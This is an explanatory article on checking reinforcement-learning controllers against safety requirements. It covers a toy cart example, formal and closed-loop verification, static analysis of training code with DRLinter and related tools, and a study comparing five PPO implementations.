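# Code analysis and formal verification of learned control software against safety requirements

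## What can be checked between a safety requirement and a running controller

Control software turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. For example, it might use the distance to the car ahead to set a braking force. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that connects the two. With reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the engineer instead writes a program that finds the rule by trial and error. The result is usually a neural network, a long formula whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Formal verification, an older discipline, proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. It is awkward to apply to learned controllers because the specification describes behaviour, which depends on weights that nobody wrote.

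### Learning a controller

Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a physical machine or a mathematical model of one. At each time step the controller observes the plant's state, the few numbers that describe its current condition, and picks an action. The function from state to action is the policy. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a pendulum that has to stay upright. Its state is an angle and an angular velocity, the action is a push one way or the other, and the policy is a network that takes two numbers and returns one.

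The designers write a reward formula that scores every step and a rule for when an episode (one run from a starting state) ends. Nobody supplies the right push for each state. The training code runs episode after episode, adjusting the weights in whatever direction seems to raise the total reward.

A toy system is enough to see this happen. Take a cart on a rail and let x be its position in metres from a mark, negative to the left. At each step the controller shifts the cart by u, so the plant is

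x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

The policy is the smallest network possible, a single weight: u = w·x. The safety requirement is that a cart which starts within 1 metre of the mark never gets more than 10 metres away from it. The reward for a step is −x(t+1)², which is highest when the cart lands on the mark. Substituting the policy into the plant gives a reward of −(1 + w)²x², and the slope of that with respect to w is −2(1 + w)x². Suppose training starts at w = +0.5, always puts the cart at x = 1, and at each update adds a tenth of the slope to w. The first slope is −3, so w drops to 0.2, then to −0.04, and after five updates it stands at about −0.51. (A practical algorithm usually has to estimate the slope from trials, since it does not have the plant's formula.)

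With w = −0.5 the state halves at each step: 1, 0.5, 0.25. With w = +0.5 it grows by half: 1, 1.5, 2.25, and on the sixth step the cart is more than 11 metres from the mark. The program produces both the safe controller (w = −0.5) and the unsafe one (w = +0.5) in the same run, about five updates apart.

### The chain from requirement to device

Several artefacts lie between the written requirement and the cart on its rail. The design is the written description of the learning problem and method: states, actions, reward, end of episode, update rule and network structure. The training code implements the design and produces the weights. The inference code computes the trained network's output on the device, and the device acts on the plant. The word "follows", which people use loosely for how each of these relates to the one before, means something different at each step.

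| Link | What "follows" would mean | Checks that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to design | A policy that scores well under the design also meets the requirement | Expert review, hazard analysis |
| Design to training code | The code carries out the states, reward, episode end and update rule in the design | Static analysis, comparison of implementations, proofs about the algorithm |
| Training code to weights | Running the code yields a policy as good as the design promises | Repeated training runs, tests on fresh episodes, convergence proofs |
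| Weights to inference code | The device computes the same function as the trained network, within a stated margin | Comparison of outputs, verification of the code |
| Inference code to behaviour on the plant | Every run of controller and plant together meets the requirement | Simulation, field tests, closed-loop verification |

The link from requirement to design is mostly a matter of human judgement, since a reward can fail to express the requirement at all. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, lays out a similar sequence for aircraft software, from requirements through data and training to verification of the model that flies. According to the report, as quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the whole training process influences the output, from the data to the specialised hardware. The link from training code to weights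 is therefore unlike compiling, where a tool translates source code into something a machine can run, and even flawless training code doesn't guarantee anything about the particular weights it produces.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) give "follows" a precise meaning for the step from weights to inference code. If the designer tolerates an error of at most R and the trained model errs by at most e on the test data, an implementation whose outputs differ from the model's by at most R − e still meets the limit, because the errors at worst add up. If e equals R, the implementation has to reproduce the model exactly. Their definition is for models that learn from examples with known right answers, which a reinforcement learning policy lacks, but the same arithmetic applies to a proven bound. If a proof keeps the network's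 command below 4.9 in every state and the limit is 5, the inference code may deviate by 0.1. Someone must also show that the deviation stays within 0.1 in every state, whereas the paper's definition covers only a finite set of samples.

The last row of the table covers the check against the requirement itself. A successful check would show that the controller meets that requirement, to the extent that the plant model is accurate, however the weights were produced, even if the training code had a bug. The earlier links are still worth checking, partly because a fault takes less work to fix before training than after, and partly because the last check is often infeasible.

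### What the source code reveals

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The cart's inference code might look like this:

```python
w = load("weights.bin")

def act(x):
    return w * x
```

An analysis tool usually begins by turning the text into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure. Here the tree has a function with one parameter, below it a return, and below that a multiplication with two leaves, w and x. Syntax checks test whether the text parses. Structural checks look for patterns in the tree, such as a function that returns a value on one path and nothing on another. Data-flow analysis traces values from where the program sets them to where it uses them, and here it would report that the command depends on x and on the contents of a file. These findings are the same whether the file holds −0.5 or +0.5.

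Writing the number into the source code hardly helps, because the two syntax trees would then differ by a minus sign, and Python's grammar does not determine which version is safe. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of template for their pendulum, a weighted sum of angle and angular velocity, and their search sets the weights to −12.05 and −5.87. If both signs were flipped, the same line of code would push the pendulum in the direction it is already falling.

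Aviation engineers meet the problem when they apply their existing rules, which require each line of code to be traced to a requirement that justifies it. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a trained network cannot meet this rule because it is one large arithmetic expression in its weights, which nobody can trace to a functional requirement. Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests run, since a branch that no test reaches may hide a fault. But in a neural network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The cart's program has only one line, and any value of x runs it.

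Source analysis can still establish facts that hold for every possible weight. If the last line read `return max(-5, min(5, w * x))`, a tool could prove that the command never exceeds 5 in either direction without opening the weights file. This bound is useful, but it does not keep the cart near the mark. With w = +0.5, the cart still runs away, by at most 5 metres a step.

### Testing and proof

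Testing means running the program on chosen inputs. For the cart, one simulated run from x = 1 exposes the bad weight by the sixth step. A network with dozens of inputs has far too many states to test them all. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2020) repeats the standard warning that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence.

Formal verification is an attempt to show their absence. It starts from a property, a precise statement that a tool can check. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form for a network f:

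x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out,

that is, for every input in one set, the output lies in another. A verifier tries either to prove the property or to find a counterexample, a specific input that violates it.

No tool can decide every property of every program. Møller and Schwartzbach trace this limit to Alan Turing and Henry Rice, whose theorems imply that all interesting questions about program behaviour are undecidable in general. A lecture at NTUA, the National Technical University of Athens, illustrates the limit with a two-line program that sets x to 17, runs some other program, and sets x to 18 if that other program ever finishes. Deciding whether x keeps the value 17 means deciding whether the other program runs forever, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that correctly for all programs. According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis can therefore be any two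 of automatic, certain to finish, and exact, but not all three.

A trained network is easier to verify than a program in general. It performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, with no loop that might run forever, so for the common architectures an algorithm can always determine in principle whether a property holds. Manino and colleagues classify this problem as NP-complete, and every known exact method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with their size. Many verifiers therefore do not guarantee an answer every time. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, covers only sound methods, but some of them are incomplete and may return "unknown".

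The cart example shows how a sound verifier can fail to prove a true property. The property is that a cart within 1 metre of the mark is still within 1 metre after the next step, so if x lies between −1 and 1, x + w·x does too. This is true for w = −0.5. A crude verifier bounds the two terms separately, with x between −1 and 1 and −0.5x between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds the bounds to get a range from −1.5 to 1.5. The range is correct but too wide, because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same x. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown". It computes the same range for w = +0.5, where the property is false.

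Splitting the input range fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the sum of the bounds runs from −0.5 to 1, and for x between −1 and 0, it runs from −1 to 0.5. Both ranges stay inside the limits, which proves the property for w = −0.5. For w = +0.5, no amount of splitting produces a proof, because x = 1 gives 1.5, a counterexample. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same routine, called branch and bound, at the scale of real networks. The verifier keeps each bound as a linear function of the input, which in the cart example would give the exact range without splitting. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

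### Network alone, or network and plant

The property in that example already included the plant, since x + w·x is the cart's next position. An open-loop property leaves out the plant and concerns only the network's outputs. For the cart, one such property is that the command lies between −5 and 5 whenever x lies between −10 and 10. Both weights satisfy it. Inspecting the weight alone cannot show which controller is safe, because that also depends on the plant. If the motor were wired backwards, so that the plant became x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t), +0.5 would be the safe weight and −0.5 the dangerous one. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) make the general point in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of the controlled system, because it ignores the physical feedback.

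A closed-loop property concerns how the network and plant behave together over time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) counts a system as safe if every trajectory reaches a goal set within a fixed number of steps and none touches an unsafe set before then. Let the cart's goal be the zone within 0.1 metres of the mark. From x = 1, the weight −0.5 gets it there on the fourth step. With w = +0.5, a five-step check misses the violation of the 10-metre limit, because the cart has only reached 7.6 metres by then. Checking more steps makes the results less precise, since closed-loop tools work with approximate sets of states and the approximation errors compound from step to step.

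A guarantee without a time limit needs a property that each step preserves. An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For w = −0.5, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant because, by the property proved above, a cart inside it is still inside after one step, and so after any number of steps. Li and colleagues also use Lyapunov functions, which are zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and shrink at every step. For V(x) = x², one step with w = −0.5 reduces V by 0.75x², so the cart gets closer to the mark. One step with w = +0.5 increases V by 1.25x². In general, V shrinks exactly when w is between −2 and 0.

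An invariant also lets a tool for open-loop properties contribute to a closed-loop proof. The proof establishes once that any controller with a certain input-output property keeps the plant safe, and a network verifier then checks that a given network has the property. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. If the blood already holds a concentration c and the limit is C, the network must never propose a dose whose own peak concentration would exceed C − c. The paper uses Rocq, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to prove that this property keeps the concentration under the limit for any number of doses, and uses the network verifier Marabou to check the property itself. The result relies on a simplified model of the body as a single compartment, and the Rocq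 proof takes Marabou's answer as an axiom. The network was trained on synthetic dosing data rather than by reinforcement learning, but the proof does not depend on how the weights were produced.

A system with a one-weight controller and a one-line plant model is easy to verify. Akinwande and colleagues name scalability as the central obstacle for the systems engineers want to build, because the best closed-loop solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles and robots.

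## DRLinter: checking training code against a model of the algorithm

Closed-loop verification needs a trained network, but training code can be checked before the network exists. A mistake in this code often raises no error message, so the program finishes and outputs weights that perform badly for no visible reason. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues present DRLinter, a tool that searches for such mistakes without running the program. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this before for reinforcement learning. DRLinter compares the structure of the code with a model of what a deep Q-learning program must contain.

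### Deep Q-learning in brief

In deep Q-learning the network takes a state and returns one number for each available action. The number is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the controller takes that action now. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the training code moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

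where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Since this target depends on the network's own estimates, training can become unstable. Programs therefore usually compute the target with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which they update only occasionally. They also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. For exploration, they sometimes take a random action instead of the one with the highest estimate.

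### The faults that developers report

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Nikanjam and colleagues collected questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and bug reports from the GitHub pages of four reinforcement learning libraries. They kept only questions with an accepted answer and reports that the maintainers had closed, for a total of 329 questions and 432 reports. They read all 761 and discarded faults in the libraries themselves, ordinary programming errors, and cases whose cause they could not work out. This left 27 faults, which they sorted into 11 types.

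To check the list of faults, the researchers wrote to 210 people who had worked on reinforcement learning code or answered questions about it, and 19 replied. The table gives the share of respondents who had met each fault and the share who called it both major and hard to fix. Developers use "environment" to mean the simulated plant and the code that computes the reward and ends the episode.

| Fault type | What goes wrong | Had met it | Major and hard |
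|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stepping | The loop never advances the environment | 37% | 5% |
| Missing terminal state | The code does not recognise the end of an episode | 58% | 5% |
| Missing reset or close | The next episode does not start afresh | 63% | 0% |
| Missing exploration | The program never takes a random action | 89% | 63% |
| Suboptimal exploration rate | Random actions are too frequent, too rare or fade too fast | 89% | 42% |
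| Wrong update rule | The formula that changes the estimates is wrong | 89% | 32% |
| Suboptimal update frequency | The code refreshes a network too often or too seldom | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong network update | The code updates the wrong network, or none | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong gradients | The code computes slopes for the wrong network | 68% | 16% |
| Wrong output layer | The network's outputs do not fit the actions | 47% | 5% |
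| Wrong output activation | The last layer forces values into the wrong range | 58% | 0% |

With only 19 respondents, each accounts for about five percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little. Missing exploration stands out, with 12 of the 19 calling it major and hard. Three respondents said the list lacked faults in how the problem is formulated, including the reward function. The team excluded these comments as not directly related to faults in programs. This boundary is defensible for a tool that inspects code, but it leaves out the part of the design that is supposed to express the safety requirement.

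### From source code to graph

DRLinter represents deep Q-learning with a meta-model, a diagram of typed nodes and the edges allowed between them. A node for the program connects to a node for the environment and a node for the learning algorithm. The environment side has nodes for initialising the environment, stepping it, detecting the terminal state, and resetting or closing it. The algorithm side includes the Q-network, the target network, exploration, and settings such as replay buffer size.

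The tool first parses the program into an abstract syntax tree. A converter then searches the tree for relevant calls, which it can recognize because libraries give them fixed names. For example, in OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments, `gym.make` creates an environment and `env.step` advances it by one time step. The converter turns each call it finds into a node or an edge in a graph that conforms to the meta-model, and it ignores the rest of the program. Two programs with different variable names and layouts can therefore produce the same graph.

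### One rule for each fault

The team wrote the checks as graph transformation rules, which an existing program called GROOVE applies. A rule consists of a pattern that must be present in the graph, a pattern that must be absent, and a change to make wherever both conditions hold. Take this training loop for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to balance a pole:

```python
env = gym.make("CartPole-v0")
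state = env.reset()
for t in range(500):
    action = agent.act(state)
    agent.learn(state, action)
```

The loop chooses 500 actions but never executes them, so the state never changes and the program receives no reward. In the graph, the program's environment has an Initialize node, but no Step node follows it.

The rule for missing stepping applies when a program has an initialised environment but no Step node directly after Initialize. Both conditions hold here, so GROOVE attaches a Faults node with the code for this fault. If the developer inserts a call to `env.step(action)` directly after the line that chooses the action, the converter adds a Step node directly after Initialize, and the rule no longer applies. DRLinter keeps applying rules until none fits, then turns the Faults nodes into a report. The whole process takes about 1.7 seconds per program.

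Missing exploration is a subtler fault, because the program does learn something. Nikanjam and colleagues found it in a Stack Overflow question from a developer whose CartPole controller had stopped improving. Reduced to its core, the code that picked the action was:

```python
def act(state):
    return argmax(q_network(state))
```

For example, suppose the cart from the previous section starts every episode at x = 1, and the controller has one step in which to move it 1 metre left or right. Moving left takes it to the mark and earns 0, while moving right takes it to x = 2 and earns −4. Suppose also that the untrained network estimates −6 for left and −2 for right. The program goes right, receives −4, and lowers its estimate for right towards −4. That estimate never falls below −6, so the program keeps driving away from the mark and never goes left, even though its estimate for right becomes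 accurate.

The accepted answer on Stack Overflow added a random choice:

```python
def act(state, episode):
    if random.random() < 2 ** (-episode / 30):
        return env.action_space.sample()
    return argmax(q_network(state))
```

In episode 0 every action is random, by episode 30 about half are, and by episode 300 about one in a thousand. The converter can recognise this construction as exploration, and a program has the fault if exploration is missing from its graph.

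Other rules depend on a number in the graph. The rule for a suboptimal exploration rate covers a bad starting value, a bad decay factor, and a missing or wrong decay formula. Whether a value is bad depends on the task, so Nikanjam and colleagues treat such a report as a prompt for the developer to look again.

### What a test on 21 programs can support

For the main part of the test, one member of the team wrote a clean program that solved CartPole, and another made 15 faulty versions by inserting faults modelled on those in the collected posts. DRLinter found the fault in every one, though the team regarded this mainly as a way to debug the tool. They also had 11 complete faulty programs from real developers, but excluded five that used other libraries or outdated versions. In the remaining six, DRLinter reported 75% of the faults (its recall), and all of its reports were correct (100% precision).

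These percentages rest on very few faults. The paper does not give the counts, but one of the six programs contained two faults, so there were at least seven. A recall of exactly 75% requires a multiple of four, so the smallest possible total is eight. If DRLinter found six of eight, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 35% to 97%. Its precision is just as uncertain, because a tool whose reports were wrong 39% of the time would still produce six correct ones in a row about one time in twenty. All 21 programs were faulty, so the test gives little indication of how often DRLinter would flag correct code. The rules, the inserted faults and the real programs also all come from the same collection of posts, so the result shows only that the method can work on the faults it was designed for.

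DRLinter also handles only deep Q-learning programs written with Gym and the neural network library TensorFlow, and it relies on a custom converter that the team calls preliminary. The team expects that other algorithms would need only a new meta-model, with the rules unchanged. That seems optimistic for exploration, since many algorithms explore by drawing actions at random from probabilities that the network produces, with no separate random branch to find. The meta-model also leaves out the inside of the network, so DRLinter missed an unsuitable activation function, the second fault in the program that had two.

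A more basic limit is that the tool compares the code with a general model of deep Q-learning, not with the design of the particular project. If the design specifies a discount factor of 0.9 and the code uses 0.99, the tool misses the error because both values give a valid deep Q-learning program. It also doesn't check the reward formula. If a programmer changes the cart's reward from −x² to x², training will favour policies that drive the cart away from the mark, but the graph stays the same.

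### Reward faults and mutation testing

A later, larger collection of faults suggests how much this omission matters. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues analysed 2,787 items from Stack Exchange sites and GitHub. They argue that the DRLinter list mostly reflects mistakes people make when they write an algorithm from scratch, whereas most engineers take a ready-made one from a library. They started from the older labels and added new ones where those did not fit. The most common fault in their collection was a suboptimal reward function, with 15 instances, while missing exploration had two. Classifying the faults took considerable judgement. Before discussion, agreement between pairs of labellers scored 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect and values below 0.667 call for rejecting the data. It rose to 0.926 after they discussed their disagreements.

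Thomas and colleagues used the collection for mutation testing, which measures the quality of a set of tests by inserting a known fault into a working program and recording whether the tests detect it. DRLinter's 15 inserted faults served the same purpose on a small scale, with the checker in place of the tests. Mutation testing takes a lot of computation in reinforcement learning, because the faulty program usually has to train a new controller, and a single run is weak evidence because training runs differ by chance. The team derived 15 ways of inserting a fault and implemented eight in a tool. On four simulated tasks, including a humanoid robot, the tool distinguished strong generators of test scenarios from weak ones more sensitively than an earlier tool called RLMutation. Tests that detect the inserted faults give better evidence about a controller, though this is still testing rather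 than formal proof.

### Broken designs and code smells

Programmers call a pattern in code a smell if it suggests poor workmanship but isn't necessarily an error. One way to tell a smell from a fault that breaks the design is to ask whether fixing it would change the trained weights. Adding the missing `env.step` call would change them, but moving a hard-coded learning rate into a settings file or adding a log would not. An exploration rate that decays too fast is a borderline case, because the code may follow its design exactly, in which case the design is at fault.

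The largest recent scan for smells in reinforcement learning code comes from a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Detection of Code Smells in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Filip, 2026). Its tool, which also works from the syntax tree, reported 4,872 smells in 51 public repositories. About 30% concerned settings written directly into the code or never tuned. Most of the rest concerned missing evaluation, missing checkpoints (saved copies of the network during training) and missing logs. Nearly all of these count as smells because repairing them would not change the weights. The exception is the untuned settings, since tuning them would change the weights, although the code may already match its design. Missing evaluation is the most serious for safety because without it developers don't know how good their policy is.

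Filip, the only annotator, checked the tool by hand on five repositories. Mean precision was about 82% and mean recall about 75%. This check covered 133 reports, less than 3% of the number in the full scan. Precision fell to 67% on a project that spreads its code over several files, because the tool examines each file alone. For example, it reported that checkpoints were missing from a program that saved them through a function in another file.

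Only 122 of the 4,872 reports concerned the agent's behaviour, where one would expect faults that break the design. The hand check included three of these reports, and all three were wrong. In each case, the tool had found `env.action_space.sample()` and reported random behaviour, but the call was the exploration step of a correct program. The same call repairs the missing-exploration fault above. Whether it is a mistake depends on the condition around it, which DRLinter's model of the algorithm can represent, unlike a search for suspicious calls.

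Other studies of code smells are less specific to the algorithm. According to Filip, Cardozo, Dusparic and Cabrera found 1,090 smells in 24 reinforcement learning projects, mostly long functions, large classes and deeply nested data. CodeSmile, by Recupito and colleagues, detects 12 kinds of smell in machine learning code generally, with a precision of 87%. Filip proposes using language models to catch problems that fixed patterns miss, but leaves the experiment to future work. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) applies a language model to static analysis of the deep learning frameworks that training code runs on, such as PyTorch. Its tool, PHOENIX, searches them for places where code in one programming language treats an array differently from the code it calls in another language.

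### Checking the shapes of arrays

Deep learning programs store their data in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. Some faults that break the design show up in a tensor's dimensions, or shape, which a tool can check without knowing the network's weights. In CartPole, the state has four numbers and the controller has two actions. If the first layer turns 4 numbers into 24 and the second turns 24 into 2, the shapes fit. If the second layer expects 32 numbers instead, they don't, and a static checker that tracks shapes line by line can report the mismatch before training starts. The program would also crash as soon as it ran, so the checker mainly saves time.

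The checker is more useful for errors that don't stop the program. Suppose the network's estimates for two stored steps are 1 and 2, and the targets are also 1 and 2. The error should be zero. But if the estimates are stored as a plain list of two numbers and the targets as a column with two rows, NumPy-style libraries stretch both arrays to a 2 × 2 grid and subtract every target from every estimate, without reporting a problem. The result is 0, 1, −1 and 0. The mean squared error is 0.5, although every estimate is right, and training will pull both estimates towards the average target of 1.5. A shape checker would detect that the result is a 2 × 2 grid instead of two numbers, provided someone has specified the intended shape.

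### Watching the training run

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares some authors with the DRLinter paper, takes the opposite approach. It presents a tool that attaches to the program and monitors it while it trains. RLExplorer records rewards, actions, states and weights, and compares them with what healthy training usually looks like. Some of its checks are exact, such as recomputing the Q-learning target from the formula and comparing the result with the program's own value. Others are rules of thumb, such as a warning when the agent repeats an action more than ten times in an episode. A controller with good reason to hold a steady command would trigger that warning.

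Bouchoucha and colleagues tried RLExplorer on 11 programs from Stack Overflow with 12 known faults, and it diagnosed 10 of the faults. Four of the programs were also among DRLinter's six. One was the CartPole program without exploration, where RLExplorer warned of an abnormal pattern in the randomness of the agent's actions and of persistent uncertainty in the network's estimates. In another of the four, the program with two faults, RLExplorer, like DRLinter, caught the exploration rate that faded too fast but missed the problem with the activation function. The other fault it missed was a wrong formula for the discounted reward.

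The two methods differ most in how long they take and what they can identify. The program without exploration took about 12 minutes to train, and RLExplorer's monitoring added a fifth to that time (the average over all 11 programs was 16%). DRLinter takes seconds and names the missing part. RLExplorer detects symptoms, so it can flag a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, but the developer has to work out the cause. According to the RLExplorer paper, one symptom can have several causes and some alarms will be false.

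They also gave 15 practitioners a program with five inserted faults. In 15 minutes without the tool, the practitioners found 0.87 faults on average, and in a further 10 minutes with it they found another 3.13. The improvement is large, but some of it is probably due to familiarity, because everyone had already studied the program before using the tool.

Neither tool is built to catch a value that changes on its way from the environment to the trainer, the code that updates the network. The environment and trainer often run as separate programs, sometimes on separate machines. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, inserted faults there in four simulated control tasks, for example by replacing a reward with zero or sending the previous observation again. Developers commonly judge a run by its learning curve, the plot of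 reward over time, but when the fault affected at most 10% of the values, a threshold on the curve detected no more than one run in ten. In one pendulum task the reward is never above zero, so when the fault set every reward to zero, the logged score was perfect. The resulting policies actually scored between −1196 and −1639.

To detect boundary faults, Gou and Lu keep a record on each side of the boundary and compare the two step by step. This method flagged all 585 faulty runs they tested and none of the fault-free ones, and it increased training time on the pendulum by about 3%. They point out that it had to succeed, since they define a boundary fault as a difference between the two sides.

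Most of these faults did surprisingly little harm to the policy. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks on the learning curve, 723 produced policies that performed within the normal range of fault-free training or better. For these tasks, then, good performance is poor evidence that the training code follows its design. The experiments used a single training algorithm and tasks with a reward at every step, and the authors caution that the same faults may do more damage elsewhere. Comparing the records also cannot detect faults inside the environment. If the environment's code computes the cart's reward with the wrong sign, the wrong value leaves the environment unchanged and the two records still agree.

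## Five versions of one algorithm: the PPO comparison

DRLinter checks training code against a hand-written model of the algorithm. When several programs implement the same algorithm, researchers can also check them against each other. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular libraries that offer proximal policy optimization (PPO). The libraries produced very different results, and when the researchers looked for the reasons, they found choices that the published algorithm leaves to the programmer.

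### What PPO specifies and what it leaves open

In PPO the network returns a probability for each action, whereas in deep Q-learning it estimates each action's value. The program picks an action at random according to these probabilities. It also learns to estimate the total reward still to come from each state. It runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and computes the advantage A of each action, which is how much better the outcome was than the estimate. Then it adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

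A lucky batch of steps could change the policy too far, so PPO caps the benefit of each change. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. In the simplified form given in the documentation of DI-engine, another library, the program maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, g), where g = (1 + ε)·A if A ≥ 0 and (1 − ε)·A if A < 0,

and ε is a small number such as 0.1. Suppose the cart moved left with probability 0.5 and the advantage was 2. Raising the probability to 0.55 makes ρ equal to 1.1 and the expression equal to 2.2. Raising it to 0.9 also gives 2.2, so the program gains nothing by going further on the evidence of this batch.

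This formula does not specify how to estimate A, how many steps to collect, or which weights to start from. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) lists 37 details of the official code, 13 of which apply to every task. One is a constant in the optimiser, the routine that turns slopes into weight changes. Its official value is a thousand times the default in the PyTorch library and appears neither in the PPO paper nor among the program's settings. The official code also changed over time, and its reported score on the game Breakout was about 275 for the first version in 2017, 114 for a 2018 revision, and 409 for the last version in 2020.

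Time limits are one detail that matters. The program trains its estimate for a state towards r + γV(s′), with r and γ as in deep Q-learning and V(s′) the estimate for the next state. If the episode ends at that step, the target is just r. CartPole stops after 500 steps even if the pole is still upright. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, balancing forever is worth 100, so the sensible target at step 500 is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The official PPO code uses 1, as if the pole had fallen, so the same state has a target of 100 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the time limit.

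The ICLR Blog Track post supports using the higher target but keeps the official behaviour to copy the original faithfully. A programmer who corrects this behaviour follows the theory but departs from the reference program. Janssens (2025) notes in *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, that some people consider the harm small, while Pardo and colleagues showed that the official behaviour can make learning unstable.

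Earlier studies measured choices like these one at a time. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that gradually lowering the learning rate improved scores, while Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) found a small gain in four tasks out of five. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that running more simulated environments in parallel made results worse. More recently, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, reported that more environments improved results when the other settings were adjusted according to a recipe. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* reports that coding tricks from another algorithm, DreamerV3, brought no general improvement when added to PPO. The effect of a detail depends on the rest of the design, so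 nobody can tell in advance which details can safely be omitted.

### Comparing programs whose results vary

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. It is useful for learned controllers because nobody has to know the right output beforehand. Because training runs differ by chance, Hundal and colleagues treated the training settings as the input and the spread of scores over several runs as the output.

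The researchers had found 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. To test that assumption, they compared OpenAI's Baselines, which contains the original PPO code, with four maintained libraries: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five the same settings and trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 agents in total. The study took about 10,000 GPU hours.

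To compare games with different point systems, they converted each agent's average reward over its last 100 episodes into

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play),

so that anything above 1 is superhuman. Each library had 280 such scores. To find out how far chance could move the results, the researchers used a stratified bootstrap. They drew five scores per game at random from the five available, allowing repeats, recalculated the summary figures, and did this many times over. They also estimated how often a run from one library would beat a run from another on the same game. They called a library better only if the 95% interval for this probability lay above one half and reached past three quarters.

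In Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines, 50% of the runs were superhuman, compared with fewer than 15% in RLlib and Tianshou. The first three performed comparably, and each outperformed both RLlib and Tianshou.

That parity held only on average. The three good libraries differed significantly in nine of the 56 games on a standard test for differences between means. The researchers used the usual 5% threshold for each game, which would flag about three games by chance even if the libraries were identical. A stricter threshold that allows for 56 tests leaves four: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull. The libraries therefore do differ, but probably in fewer than nine games.

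### Reading the source code for causes

Hundal and colleagues then read the source code of the three good libraries. When they found a difference, they removed it, trained again and checked whether the scores still diverged. This retest is slow, but without it they could not tell whether a code difference affected the scores. They did not report one for their smaller pilot study of deep Q-learning, which covered five implementations and three games. In that study, they found that Stable Baselines3 starts reducing random exploration immediately, while Google's Dopamine library waits, and that the two fill in missing frames differently at the start of a game. Either difference might explain the different learning curves.

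For PPO, the difference that mattered was the length of an episode. Each program creates its game with a line like this:

```python
env = gym.make("AtlantisNoFrameskip-v4")
```

In Baselines, `gym` refers to the older Gym library. The other two use its successor, Gymnasium, which cuts an episode off after 108,000 frames, or 27,000 steps at four frames per step. Gym's default limit is 100,000 steps, according to the ICLR Blog Track post. When Hundal and colleagues set the limit in Baselines to 27,000 steps, its average score on Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 848,000, close to the other two. The significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared.

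They attribute the effect to training, because agents spent longer in a game before it restarted. The effect may also come partly from how the score is measured. The score is a total over an episode, so a policy that survives can collect more points when the episode lasts longer. This would also fit the results in Double Dunk and Tennis, where the agents lost overall and longer episodes came with heavier defeats.

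The other two differences concerned gradients, the slopes the program uses to change the weights. All three libraries clip gradients, shortening any that are too long, but Baselines does this with a TensorFlow function and the others with a PyTorch function. Baselines also averages gradients over several processes. Switching off clipping in all three libraries did not remove the discrepancies in any of the nine games, and neither did switching off averaging in Baselines.

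The score differences in six games were still unexplained. Chopper Command is the clearest case, with about 900 points in Baselines and between 5,500 and 6,100 in the others. After Hundal and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies that could plausibly explain these differences. One involved timeouts, and the other involved value clipping, which limits how far the estimates of future reward can move in one update. The paper reports no retest for either.

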